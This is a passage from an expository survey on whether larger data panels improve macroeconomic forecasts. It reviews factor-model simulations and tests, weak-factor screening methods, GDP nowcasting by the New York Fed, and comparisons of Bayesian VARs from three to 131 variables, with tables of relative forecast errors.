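In their first simulation, Boivin and Ng mixed three kinds of artificial series. Between 20 and 60 were clean, up to 15 had larger error variances, and up to 60 had errors correlated with those of the clean series. They tried 12,150 combinations, simulated each a thousand times, and measured the share of the true factors' variance that the estimated factors explained. They then regressed this share on the number of series of each kind and on other features of the data.

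They estimate that adding ten clean series raises the fit by about 0.06 when the panel already has 20 clean series and by 0.03 when it has 40. Adding the first ten series with correlated errors lowers the fit by about 0.04. Extracting too few factors has a larger effect, lowering the fit by about 0.22 for each missing factor.

Adding noisy series improves the fit at first and then worsens it. Boivin and Ng put the turning point at about 22 noisy series, but their coefficients imply that the fit peaks at about 11 and that the whole gain is gone by 22. The figure of 22 is also an extrapolation, since they never simulated more than 15. Within the simulated range, the gain falls only slightly after the peak, from about 0.105 with 11 noisy series to 0.09 with 15. However, their regression holds the average importance of the common factors constant, and adding noisy series lowers that average,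 so the actual turning point may come earlier.

The second simulation has no correlated errors. Two factors drive the data. Target A depends on the first factor and target B on the second, and both are equally predictable. The starting panel has 20 series that load only on the first factor and 20 that load less strongly, and only on the second. The table shows forecast errors as the panel grows, measured relative to the predictable part of each target. A value of 1 means the forecast is no better than one that ignores the factors.

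| Panel | Series | Fit, two factors | Error for A, one factor | Error for B, one factor | Error for A, two factors | Error for B, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 series on each factor | 40 | 0.944 | 0.222 | 1.070 | 0.185 | 0.300 |
| Plus 40 of pure noise | 80 | 0.942 | 0.223 | 1.070 | 0.187 | 0.304 |
| Plus 40 mainly on the second factor | 80 | 0.955 | 0.825 | 0.579 | 0.187 | 0.253 |
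| Plus 40 mainly on the second and 20 mainly on the first | 100 | 0.955 | 0.594 | 0.838 | 0.186 | 0.251 |

Adding 60 informative series raises the fit only from 0.944 to 0.955. Adding 40 series of pure noise lowers it by only 0.002, consistent with the example above, where principal components gave noisy series little weight.

The composition of the panel matters much more when the forecaster extracts too few factors. With the original 40 series, the first component mostly captures the first factor and forecasts A well. Adding 40 series that depend mainly on the second factor changes what the first component measures, and the one-component forecast error for A rises from 0.222 to 0.825. Boivin and Ng call this oversampling. The error rises even though each added series carries some information about the factors and none has correlated errors. Adding a second component solves the problem in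 this simulation, but in a real panel the factor that matters for the target could rank fourth or tenth.

### The test on 147 US series

Boivin and Ng then forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes twelve months ahead for 1971–1998. The activity measures were industrial production, real personal income less transfers, real manufacturing and trade sales, and payroll employment. They re-estimated the factors every month and added them to an AR(4). They used an information criterion to choose how many factors to include, up to six, and usually included two.

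They compared several ways of using the panel. To reduce correlation between errors, they found the series whose error most closely matched each series' own, and dropped it. When two series were each other's closest match, they kept the one with the stronger common component. Applying the same rule to the second-closest matches left 33 series. They also tried the two sets of weights and tried splitting the panel into categories. The table shows forecast errors relative to those of the AR(4), averaged over the four targets of each kind.

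| Series behind the factors | Number | Real activity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 147 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| Screened on full-sample residuals | 33 | 0.723 | 0.811 |
| Screened on residuals up to each date | 33 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| Whole panel, less weight on noisy series | 147 | 0.656 | 0.896 |
| Whole panel, less weight on correlated errors | 147 | 0.719 | 0.811 |
| Output, employment, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.003 | 0.843 |
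| Interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices | 46 | 0.632 | 1.045 |
| Housing, inventories, orders and stock prices | 41 | 1.018 | 0.854 |

The best screened result used a list of 33 series chosen from residuals for the whole period, which no forecaster had at the time. It was also sensitive to the number of factors. When Boivin and Ng computed the residuals from three factors instead of six, the relative error for real activity rose from 0.723 to 0.937. When they used only residuals up to each date, the relative error was 0.752 with either number of factors, almost the same as for the whole panel, but the price forecasts were somewhat worse than the whole panel's. The test therefore supports the claim that 33 series can forecast activity about as well as 147, but it gives little reason to expect them to do better.

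Factors from 46 nominal series forecast real activity better than factors from the whole panel, with a relative error of 0.632 against 0.759. The difference was larger for payrolls (0.645 against 0.919). Factors from the 60 real series did not improve on the AR(4), probably because the AR(4) already included four lags of the target, which is itself a real series. For prices, though, only the nominal factors did worse than the AR(4).

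Boivin and Ng attribute this to oversampling. The panel has more real series than nominal ones, so its first component is a real factor, and the nominal factors that help predict activity rank lower. Those nominal factors ranked first when Boivin and Ng extracted factors from the nominal series alone.

They admit that their categories and rules are ad hoc. Some of the differences may also be luck, because they compared about a dozen ways of estimating the factors on the same eight targets. As a check, they forecast all 147 series. Using the whole panel unweighted was the best method for only about 10 per cent of them, and giving less weight to series with correlated errors beat it for about 65 per cent. With weighting, the forecaster doesn't have to discard any series.

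### Weak factors

Like the nominal factors, a factor that affects only a few series explains little of the panel's variance, so principal components rank it low. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (Hounyo and Li, 2026) gives the example of interest-rate and corporate bond spreads, which move with only a few interest-rate and credit series but are among the most reliable predictors of output growth and recessions.

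Economists measure a factor's strength by the sum of its squared loadings. In the standard theory, this sum grows in proportion to the number of series N. They call a factor weak if the sum grows more slowly, in proportion to N^α for some α below 1. In a panel of 100 series, a factor with a loading of 1 on ten series and 0 on the other ninety has a sum of 10, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

In 2012 Alexei Onatski studied the extreme case of α = 0, in which the sum stops growing altogether. The factor's eigenvalue then remains about as large as those of the noise, and principal components do not converge to the true factor however large the panel becomes. This left open what happens between the two extremes. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, a paper they revised in 2023, showed that the average squared error in the estimated factors is of the order of

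1/N^α + (N^{1−α}/T)².

With α = 0.5, 100 series give about as much precision as 10 would under the standard theory, and halving the first term takes four times as many series. The second term shrinks only if T is large enough relative to N^{1−α}. The estimates therefore converge for any α above zero, but they converge more slowly and need a longer history. If the factors differ in strength, these conditions depend on the weakest one.

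A forecaster needs an accurate estimate of the factor in the latest month, not just estimates that are accurate on average over the whole sample. In their paper on weaker loadings, Bai and Ng proved that the estimate for any particular month converges if α is above 1/3, but their confidence intervals require an α above 1/2. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, extended the confidence intervals to every α between 0 and 1, under conditions on how the errors depend on one another. Weak loadings do not slow the convergence of the estimated common components, because a weak factor contributes little to them, so a good fit to the panel does not guarantee that the factors are accurate.

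A rough calculation shows when irrelevant series start to harm the estimate of a factor. If N₁ series respond to the factor and the rest do not, N^{1−α}/T becomes N/(N₁T), which has to be close to zero. With 300 months and ten relevant series, this ratio is 0.03 in a panel of 100 and 0.5 in a panel of 1,500. Irrelevant series should therefore do little harm to a factor that affects ten others in a panel about the size of FRED-MD, but they can ruin the estimate in a panel of thousands. The result for the smaller panel agrees with the small effect of pure noise in the second simulation.

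### Screening series before extracting factors

A forecaster with a very large panel can first discard the series that seem irrelevant and then extract factors from the rest. Chao and Swanson (2022) argue for doing this in FAVARs in *Selecting the Relevant Variables for Factor Estimation in a Factor-Augmented VAR Model*. They describe a one-factor example with so many irrelevant series that the estimated factor goes to zero whatever the true factor's value. They propose testing each series with a statistic scaled by its own variability, so that it tolerates the extreme values common in economic data. As the panel and the sample grow, the probability of keeping an irrelevant series or dropping a relevant one goes to zero, and principal components can again estimate the factors from the selected series.

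A simpler rule is to keep the series most correlated with the target. In *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang show that selecting series this way only once can fail in two opposite ways.

Screening series by their correlation with the target can drop too few of them. If a strong factor affects every series, a weak one affects only a few, and the target depends on both, then every series is correlated with the target through the strong factor. Screening therefore removes nothing, and principal components still miss the weak factor.

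Selecting series by their correlation with the target can also drop series that the forecaster needs. Suppose the target depends only on factor 1. Half of the series equal factor 1 plus factor 2, apart from noise, and the other half equal factor 2 plus noise. The two factors are independent and have the same variance. The second half is uncorrelated with the target, so the forecaster drops it. From the first half alone, the forecaster can estimate only the sum of the two factors, which explains half of the variance of factor 1. With the whole panel, the forecaster could have estimated factor 2 from the second half and subtracted it from the sum to recover factor 1, apart from the noise.

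Giglio and colleagues solve both problems by screening repeatedly:

1. Select the series most correlated with the target.
2. Extract one factor from them by principal components.
3. Regress the target and every series, including the ones not selected, on this factor, and keep the residuals.
4. Repeat the first three steps on the residuals, and stop when hardly any series is still correlated with what remains of the target.

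In the second example, the first round finds the sum of the two factors. The rest of the target is half the difference between factor 1 and factor 2, and the residuals of the series dropped earlier are strongly correlated with it. The second round selects those series and finds the difference. The sum and the difference together give factor 1.

In large samples, the method can miss only factors that are irrelevant to the target, so its forecasts still converge to the best possible ones. This result does not cover factors as weak as Onatski's. Giglio and colleagues also show that partial least squares can suffer from the same bias as principal components when factors are weak. They tested their method on inflation, industrial production and unemployment, using 127 FRED-MD series and hundreds of professional forecasts, and report that it performed well. Zhang's doctoral thesis (2024) includes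 a later version of this work. *Test Assets and Weak Factors* (Giglio, Xiu and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to asset prices, where choosing suitable assets can turn a weak factor into a strong one.

Hounyo and Li add a step before the screening, multiplying each series by its slope in a regression of the target on that series so that better predictors carry more weight in the factors. They tested this on eight quarterly US targets from late 2011 to the end of 2024, with more than 1,500 monthly predictors. For house prices eight quarters ahead, the method's RMSFE relative to an autoregression was 0.282, compared with 0.578 for ordinary principal components. For oil prices four quarters ahead, the figures were 0.627 and 0.929. Scaling without screening did better in a few cases, mostly one quarter ahead.

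A forecast error more than a third below an autoregression's is surprisingly low for the price of oil, which traders have strong incentives to predict. The test also covers only 53 quarters, including the pandemic, and the series that the method selected changed markedly in March 2020. The comparison with principal components is more informative than the size of the gains, because both methods used the same predictors. It suggests that screening helps in a panel of 1,500 series. But Hounyo and Li did not set out to test whether the extra series were worth collecting, which would require comparing their forecasts with those from a much smaller panel.

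## Factor forecasts and nowcasts from small and large panels

A forecaster can test whether extra series are worth collecting by predicting the same target from panels of different sizes. Most published comparisons find that between a dozen and fifty well-chosen series forecast about as well as a hundred or more. Publication dates also matter when the target is the current quarter, because a series published early can improve the forecast even if later figures make it redundant.

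### From 149 series to 215

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson (2002) forecast eight US targets over 1970–1998, the same eight that Boivin and Ng later used. Their panel had 215 monthly series, of which 149 covered the whole period from 1959. They estimated the factors first from the 149 complete series and then from all 215, using the EM algorithm to fill the gaps. The table shows MSFEs relative to an autoregression, averaged over the four targets of each kind.

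| Months ahead | Real activity, 149 series | Real activity, 215 series | Prices, 149 series | Prices, 215 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The 66 extra series helped a little at the shorter horizons and made the two-year price forecasts worse. The standard errors of the individual ratios ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3, so most of these differences are probably noise. Stock and Watson also doubled the complete panel by adding the previous month's value of every series. In a version of the model without lagged factors, the relative MSFE for twelve-month-ahead forecasts stayed at 0.61 for manufacturing and trade sales and rose from 0.88 to 1.02 for employment.

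The gain over models with only a few variables was much larger. For manufacturing and trade sales twelve months ahead, the relative MSFE was 0.48 with 215 series, 0.82 for a regression on 11 leading indicators and 0.98 for a three-variable VAR. The comparison favored the leading indicators, because Stock and Watson had chosen them partly for their forecasting record over the same decades. The test used the data as they stood in May 1999, so all these ratios may differ from those a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

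The number of factors mattered more than the number of series. With all 215 series, the relative MSFE for industrial production twelve months ahead was 1.06 with one factor, 0.63 with two and 0.54 with four. The second factor mostly reflected interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilization. For consumer prices, one factor was best, with a relative MSFE of 0.64, against 0.76 with three. Stock and Watson had found in 1999 that a single factor from measures of real activity alone gave inflation forecasts with MSFEs about 10 per cent lower than those of the best forecasts from the whole panel.

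They ended the 2002 paper by asking whether 500 series would forecast better, and whether 100 would do much worse. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Watson (2003) found that the gains beyond about 50 series were small. This agrees with the earlier calculation from Bai and Ng's formula that going from 50 series to 100 lowers the forecast error variance by only 1 per cent.

### One series from each category

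Tests on European data gave similar results. Caggiano, Kapetanios and Labhard (2011), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis? Results for the euro area…*, tested factor forecasts for the euro area, its six largest economies and the United Kingdom. Alvarez, Camacho and Pérez-Quirós (2012), in *Finite sample performance of small versus large scale dynamic factor models*, report that factors from pre-screened series in that study often forecast as well as or better than factors from larger sets. The preferred set sometimes contained only a fifth of the original series, a share similar to Boivin and Ng's 33 out of 147.

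Alvarez and colleagues chose series by a simpler rule. They took 146 of the US series, which Stock and Watson had sorted into 13 categories such as output, employment, housing and prices. From each category they kept the one series with the highest average correlation with the others. This was often the total, such as total industrial production, total payroll employment or the consumer price index for all items.

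They then forecast four targets over 1971–1998 using an autoregression plus factors from either the 13 series or all 146. The table shows errors relative to the autoregression alone.

| Target | 1 month, 146 series | 1 month, 13 series | 6 months, 146 series | 6 months, 13 series | 12 months, 146 series | 12 months, 13 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
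| Payroll employment | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Consumer prices | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Producer prices | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The small panel did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and worse in two, although its advantage is clear only for producer price forecasts. Alvarez and colleagues label these ratios relative RMSFEs but discuss them as relative mean squared errors. The panels rank the same either way, but the size of the gains over the autoregression is uncertain.

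The test does not isolate the effect of panel size, because the two models also used different estimation methods and different criteria for choosing the number of factors. The number of factors again made a large difference. For consumer prices twelve months ahead, imposing a single factor lowered the relative error to 0.75 with either panel.

### Why a small panel can measure the factor better

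Alvarez and colleagues used simulations to find out when the small model is more accurate. One factor drives ten categories. Each category has a main series, equal to the factor plus category-specific noise, and ten detailed series, each equal to the main series plus its own noise. The small model uses either the ten main series or one detailed series from each category, and the large model uses all 100 detailed series. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated factor with 50 periods of data and no correlation between categories. Persistence is the coefficient on the factor's previous value.

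| Persistence of the factor | Correlation of noise within a category | 10 main series | 10 detailed series | 100 detailed series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.101 | 0.195 | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | up to 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.195 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | up to 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.191 | 0.236 |
| 0.75 | none | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.382 |
| 0.75 | up to 0.9 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.444 |

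Using the ten main series favors the small panel, because they lack the extra noise in each of the 100 detailed series. In practice, a large panel would include these totals as well. Comparing 10 detailed series with 100 is fairer.

Correlation within categories again limits the benefit of averaging. With correlations of up to 0.9, averaging ten detailed series removes only about a quarter of the variance of their series-specific noise. At low persistence, the large model is therefore about as accurate as the small one with detailed series. The large model does worse with an unbalanced panel. Its error rose from 0.185 to 0.320 when Alvarez and colleagues took 20 series from one category and only five from each of two others.

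Persistence appears to reduce accuracy even more, but this effect may come from how the large model handles sample averages. If the noise were independent, a plain average of the 100 series would have an error of about 0.11 at any level of persistence. Principal components analysis, however, normally subtracts each series' sample average first. A persistent factor can stay above or below its long-run average for much of a 50-period sample, and subtracting the sample average then removes part of the factor.

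The sample average of the factor has a variance of about 0.02 when persistence is 0.1, 0.08 when it is 0.5 and 0.30 when it is 0.75. These differences are close to the increases in the large model's error, which rises from 0.124 to 0.175 and then to 0.382. If variation in the sample average causes these increases, a constant in the forecasting equation would absorb them, and they would be small anyway in a sample of several hundred months. Persistence would then be a weaker argument for small panels than correlation within categories.

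Poor factor estimates also harm forecasts less than these errors suggest. From the most favourable setting to a very unfavourable one, the large model's error in estimating the factor rose by 366 per cent, but its forecast error rose by only 36 per cent. For a highly persistent target, the forecast error rose by 23 per cent, because the forecast relies more on the target's own past values.

### Totals and their components

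Many series in a large panel are components of other series in it. If car production falls and electricity production rises by the same amount, total industrial production does not change. The two components then help a forecaster only if they affect the target differently. Including the components also gives industrial production more weight in the factors.

The 13-series test suggests that for US output, employment and prices, the components mostly duplicate information in the totals. Replacing 19 output series with total industrial production and 25 labour market series with total payrolls, along with similar cuts elsewhere, reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The larger panel was noticeably more accurate, however, for industrial production six months ahead and employment one month ahead.

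Detail by country may be more useful. In *Nowcasting and aggregation*, Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025) compared direct nowcasts of euro area GDP with weighted sums of nowcasts for 19 member countries. They concluded that small and medium-sized countries provide important information, particularly when the test period includes the pandemic. They used a machine learning panel regression with daily news data, so the result does not show that adding the same countries to a factor model would help. Thirty series for each of the 19 countries would make a panel of 570, many of which would closely track the same European business cycle.

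### The uneven end of the data

The US government publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP, the advance estimate, about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, forecasters have to infer growth from a monthly panel with a ragged edge. On July 19, 2019, the latest regional business surveys covered July, the latest employment and retail sales figures covered June, and the latest data on exports, imports and job openings covered May.

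Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, estimated factors from about 200 US series and used the Kalman filter to update the factors, and thus the GDP forecast, after each group of data releases. Bańbura and Modugno (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets with Arbitrary Pattern of Missing Data*, adapted the EM algorithm to handle series that differ in frequency and starting date. Their version allows each idiosyncratic component to depend on its own past.

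To combine monthly series with quarterly GDP, the model treats monthly GDP growth as an unobserved series. Second-quarter growth compares the average level in April to June with the average level in January to March. With all growth rates at annual rates, it is approximately

(g_Feb + 2g_Mar + 3g_Apr + 2g_May + g_Jun)/9,

where g is growth in the month shown. By the same formula, growth in June has a weight of 2/9 in third-quarter growth, twice its weight in the second quarter. June's data can therefore tell a forecaster more about the quarter that is starting than about the one that is ending.

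### How a release changes the nowcast

The model produces a forecast for every series, not only for GDP. When an agency publishes a new figure, the difference between that figure and the model's forecast is the surprise, which forecasters also call news. For a single release,

new nowcast = old nowcast + weight × (published figure − model's forecast of it).

The weight is the covariance between the surprise and the error in the old nowcast, divided by the variance of the surprise. Even a very bad figure leaves the nowcast unchanged if the model had predicted it. In *Nowcasting*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin used this link between surprises and revisions to study euro area GDP in the last quarter of 2008.

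In the earlier Kalman filter example, the payroll surprise was −0.6 and its weight was 0.5, so the estimated factor fell by 0.3. If one unit of the factor corresponds to 2 percentage points of GDP growth, the surprise's weight in the GDP nowcast is 2 × 0.5, or 1, and the nowcast falls by 0.6 percentage points.

The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) gives figures for the Staff Nowcast, the bank's dynamic factor model of US GDP growth, which it updated every Friday. The table shows how many percentage points some of the July 2019 data releases added to the nowcasts for two quarters.

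| Release | Model's forecast | Published figure | Surprise | Effect on second quarter | Effect on third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June payrolls, change in thousands | 90.3 | 224.0 | +133.7 | +0.020 | +0.089 |
| June retail sales, % change | 0.166 | 0.426 | +0.260 | +0.018 | +0.056 |
| June building permits, change in thousands | −8.62 | −79.0 | −70.4 | −0.048 | −0.157 |
| July New York manufacturing survey, index | −2.31 | 4.30 | +6.6 | +0.001 | +0.106 |
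| July Philadelphia manufacturing survey, index | 4.24 | 21.8 | +17.6 | −0.016 | +0.209 |

The weight for retail sales was 0.069 for the second quarter, which gives the effect of 0.018 (0.069 × 0.260), and 0.217 for the third quarter. Together, the releases and data revisions in the week to July 19 lowered the second-quarter nowcast from 1.49 to 1.41 per cent and raised the third-quarter nowcast from 1.75 to 1.88 per cent.

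The Philadelphia survey covers manufacturers in a single region, yet it moved the third-quarter nowcast more than twice as much as the national payroll figure did. The survey was one of the first sources of data on July. It had almost no effect on the second-quarter nowcast, since that quarter was over and the model already contained most of the monthly data for it.

### Many series or early ones

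Suppose that before any data for a month arrive, the predicted factor has an error variance of 0.5. A survey then measures the factor with a noise variance of 1, and an official series measures it with a noise variance of 0.25. The remaining error variance depends on what has been published:

| Order of publication | After the first release | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Survey first | 0.333 | 0.143 |
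| Official series first | 0.167 | 0.143 |

The survey lowers the error variance by 0.167 if it comes out before the official series, but by only 0.024 if it comes out after. Five such surveys with independent noise, all published after the official series, would together lower it by 0.076, less than half as much as one early survey. Once both releases are available, their order makes no difference, so the survey is most useful to someone who needs an estimate before the official figure appears.

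In a 2006 working-paper version of their study, Giannone, Reichlin and Small found that the Philadelphia survey had a larger effect on their nowcasts than the monthly employment report did. Once they controlled for publication dates, official data on the real economy became much more important. A test on a complete historical panel would therefore undervalue surveys, because it includes official figures that a forecaster would not yet have had.

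Data publication dates are not a reason to use a very large panel. Alvarez and colleagues report that Bańbura and Modugno, in the 2010 version of their paper, compared euro area panels of 14, 46 and 101 series and got the best forecasts from the smallest. In another euro area study, Bańbura and Rünstler found that a factor model's forecasts relied mainly on a relatively small set of indicators. The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed its short-term forecasting models in 2015 and adopted a set of models that uses about 30 monthly indicators.

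### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016. The bank chose the series that financial markets follow closely and left out most sectoral detail. It suspended publication in September 2021 because pandemic data were too volatile for the model, and resumed in September 2023 with a new version. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) lists 35 series, including GDP. These are the old model's series without capacity utilization, which the bank dropped because it moved so closely with industrial production, and a producer price index, which it dropped because of inconsistent data.

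The redesign mainly changed the model's dynamics. Almuzara and colleagues added stochastic volatility, an adjustment for outliers and a slowly changing growth trend, and let each factor depend on the past values of the others. Every series responds to a global factor, and smaller groups of series also respond to factors for surveys, the labour market and nominal variables. A fifth factor is active only from March to September 2020. The estimation uses all data since 1985, while the old model used only the latest 15 years.

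To test the new version, they reconstructed its nowcasts from the data available at each date. The table shows mean squared errors against the advance GDP estimate, in squared percentage points at annual rates.

| Time before the GDP release | Old model, 2006–2019 | New model, 2006–2019 | New model, late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| One month | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
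| One day | 1.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Before the pandemic, two months of new data lowered the new model's mean squared error by about 40 per cent. This shows the value of recent data, but not the effect of panel size, because the number of series did not change. The redesign itself made little difference to accuracy in those years. Business surveys accounted for 21 per cent of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019, more than any other category, followed by labour market data at 14 per cent. However, a series can move the nowcast without making it more accurate, and Almuzara and colleagues did not test the model with individual categories removed.

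The later period covers only ten quarters, and the first quarter of 2022 accounts for almost 40 per cent of the squared error of the final nowcasts. The model forecast growth of 4.1 per cent in that quarter, and the advance estimate was −1.4. A constant forecast of 2 per cent would have had a mean squared error of 9.0 over the period, not much worse than the model's 7.7 on the day before the release. The model's results also benefit from hindsight, because the bank designed the new version after seeing the pandemic data. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) describes similar difficulties with traditional forecasting methods at the ECB.

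The New York Fed has published the new nowcast weekly since the relaunch. On September 19, 2025, it stood at 2.10 per cent for the third quarter, up from 2.08 per cent a week earlier, according to investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025). The effects of the New York and Philadelphia surveys almost offset each other, and retail sales accounted for the increase.

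## Forecast accuracy of VARs with three to more than a hundred variables

In comparisons of VARs of different sizes, too, most of the improvement in forecasts comes with the first 20 or so variables. Larger models sometimes forecast employment or output even better, and with enough shrinkage their point forecasts are rarely much worse. But the smallest models in the two best-known comparisons had no shrinkage, so the published tables overstate how much the added variables contributed.

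### Three, seven, 20 and 131 variables

Most later work builds on the experiment that Bańbura and colleagues published in 2010, when a typical VAR had between three and ten variables. They estimated four models of the US economy on monthly data:

- The three-variable model contained payroll employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate.
- The seven-variable model added commodity prices, two measures of bank reserves and the M2 money stock.
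- The 20-variable model added 13 well-known indicators, including industrial production, unemployment, housing starts, hourly earnings, stock prices and the exchange rate.
- The 131-variable model used a whole panel that Stock and Watson had assembled, with many series for separate sectors.

All four models had 13 lags. Every month, Bańbura and her co-authors re-estimated them on the latest ten years of data and forecast up to twelve months ahead. They chose λ for each model size using data from the 1960s and left it unchanged. The table shows MSFEs for 1971–2003 relative to a random walk with drift, for the three variables that all the models shared. The last three columns add the sum-of-coefficients prior, which does not affect the unshrunk three-variable model.

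| Variable | Months ahead | 3 | 7 | 20 | 131 | 7, sum prior | 20, sum prior | 131, sum prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| | 6 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| | 12 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
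| | 3 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| | 6 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | 12 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Funds rate | 1 | 1.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 3 | 1.77 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| | 6 | 2.08 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| | 12 | 2.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

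Bańbura and colleagues concluded that forecasters do not need more than the 20 main variables. This fits the results for prices and the funds rate, where adding the other 111 variables makes little difference once the model includes the sum-of-coefficients prior. It fits employment less well, because with that prior, going from 20 variables to 131 lowered the MSFE by 27 per cent three months ahead and by 24 per cent six months ahead. The large panel includes employment by industry, which may explain the gain. The tables give no standard errors, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

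The random walk with drift is a weak benchmark for employment because it predicts average growth every month, even though strong or weak growth tends to last. This makes all the models look good but does not affect the comparison between them. The test also used a single data set that ended in December 2003 and included revisions that a forecaster in 1975 could not have seen, so it cannot show how the four sizes would have ranked in real time.

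Aptech, a software company, repeated the exercise with FRED-MD series up to January 2026. In its *Replication*, accuracy does not deteriorate as the number of variables rises from three to 68, as long as the prior shrinks the coefficients enough, though this is a weaker result than an improvement.

### How much of the gain comes from size

The one-month forecast error for employment falls from 1.14 with three variables to 0.46 with 131. This is partly because the larger models contain more information and partly because they have a prior that controls overfitting, which the three-variable model lacks.

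Bańbura and colleagues also estimated the small models with fewer lags, choosing the number by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a lag only if the fit improves by more than a penalty for the extra coefficients. They tested a FAVAR too, which adds factors from the 131-variable panel to the three-variable model. The table shows relative MSFEs for forecasts one month ahead.

| Model | Control on overfitting | Employment | Consumer prices | Funds rate |
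|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | none, 13 lags | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| 3 variables | BIC | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 7 variables | none, 13 lags | 7.56 | 5.61 | 6.39 |
| 7 variables | BIC | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| 7 variables | shrinkage | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 3 variables and 3 factors | none, 13 lags | 3.02 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 3 variables and 3 factors | BIC | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 3 variables and 3 factors | shrinkage | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
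| 20 variables | shrinkage | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 131 variables | shrinkage | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Choosing the lags by BIC cuts the three-variable model's error for employment from 1.14 to 0.73, which closes 60 per cent of the gap between the unshrunk three-variable model and the 131-variable one. It closes 78 per cent of the gap for the funds rate and 87 per cent for consumer prices. Most of the apparent gain from size one month ahead therefore comes from controlling overfitting. A three-variable model with shrinkage might have closed more of the gap, but the main tables do not include one.

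The added variables still improve the employment forecasts. Going from three variables with BIC to 131 with shrinkage lowers the one-month error from 0.73 to 0.46, and the three-month error from 0.76 to 0.38. For consumer prices twelve months ahead, the error falls from 0.56 to 0.44.

With nothing to limit overfitting, the larger, seven-variable model forecasts poorly. Each equation has 7 × 13 + 1 = 92 coefficients and about 120 months of data, and the relative MSFE for employment is 7.56. Twelve months ahead it is 22.3, and 47.1 for the funds rate. The textbook formula for the error variance with k coefficients and T observations, σ²(1 + k/T), implies a much smaller penalty because it assumes that the regressors take the same values in the forecast period as in the sample. When they take new values, the variance is closer to σ²T/(T − k), which grows without limit as k approaches T. This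 is about 4.3σ² with 120 months, or about 7σ² if the first 13 months serve only as lags and 107 remain.

The FAVAR's accuracy also depends heavily on lag length. With three factors and 13 lags, the FAVAR forecasts far worse than a random walk, but with lags chosen by BIC it is about as accurate as the 20-variable VAR for employment and prices. The 131-variable VAR is more accurate than the BIC version in most cases. The exception is the funds rate twelve months ahead, where the FAVAR's relative MSFE is 1.46 and the VAR's is 1.93. Adding the sum-of-coefficients prior makes the VAR more accurate there too, but the FAVAR did not have that prior, so this is not evidence against factors.

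### Up to 168 variables

Koop (2011), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, ran a similar test on quarterly US data for 1959–2008, using models with four lags and 3, 20, 40 or 168 variables. Going from 20 to 40 variables added mostly aggregates and business surveys, while going from 40 to 168 added mostly components of totals already in the model. He forecast output growth, the change in inflation and the change in the funds rate from 1970 onwards, using both an expanding window and a ten-year rolling window.

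He compared several priors, including the version of the Minnesota prior used in the 2010 experiment. For models with up to 20 variables, he also tried a selection prior, which treats each coefficient as coming from either a very narrow distribution around zero or a wide one, with the data helping to determine which. The table shows MSFEs relative to a random walk, using the expanding window. It gives results for the three-variable model without shrinkage in one column and with the selection prior in the next. The larger models use the Minnesota prior.

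| Target | Quarters ahead | 3, no shrinkage | 3, selection prior | 20 | 40 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
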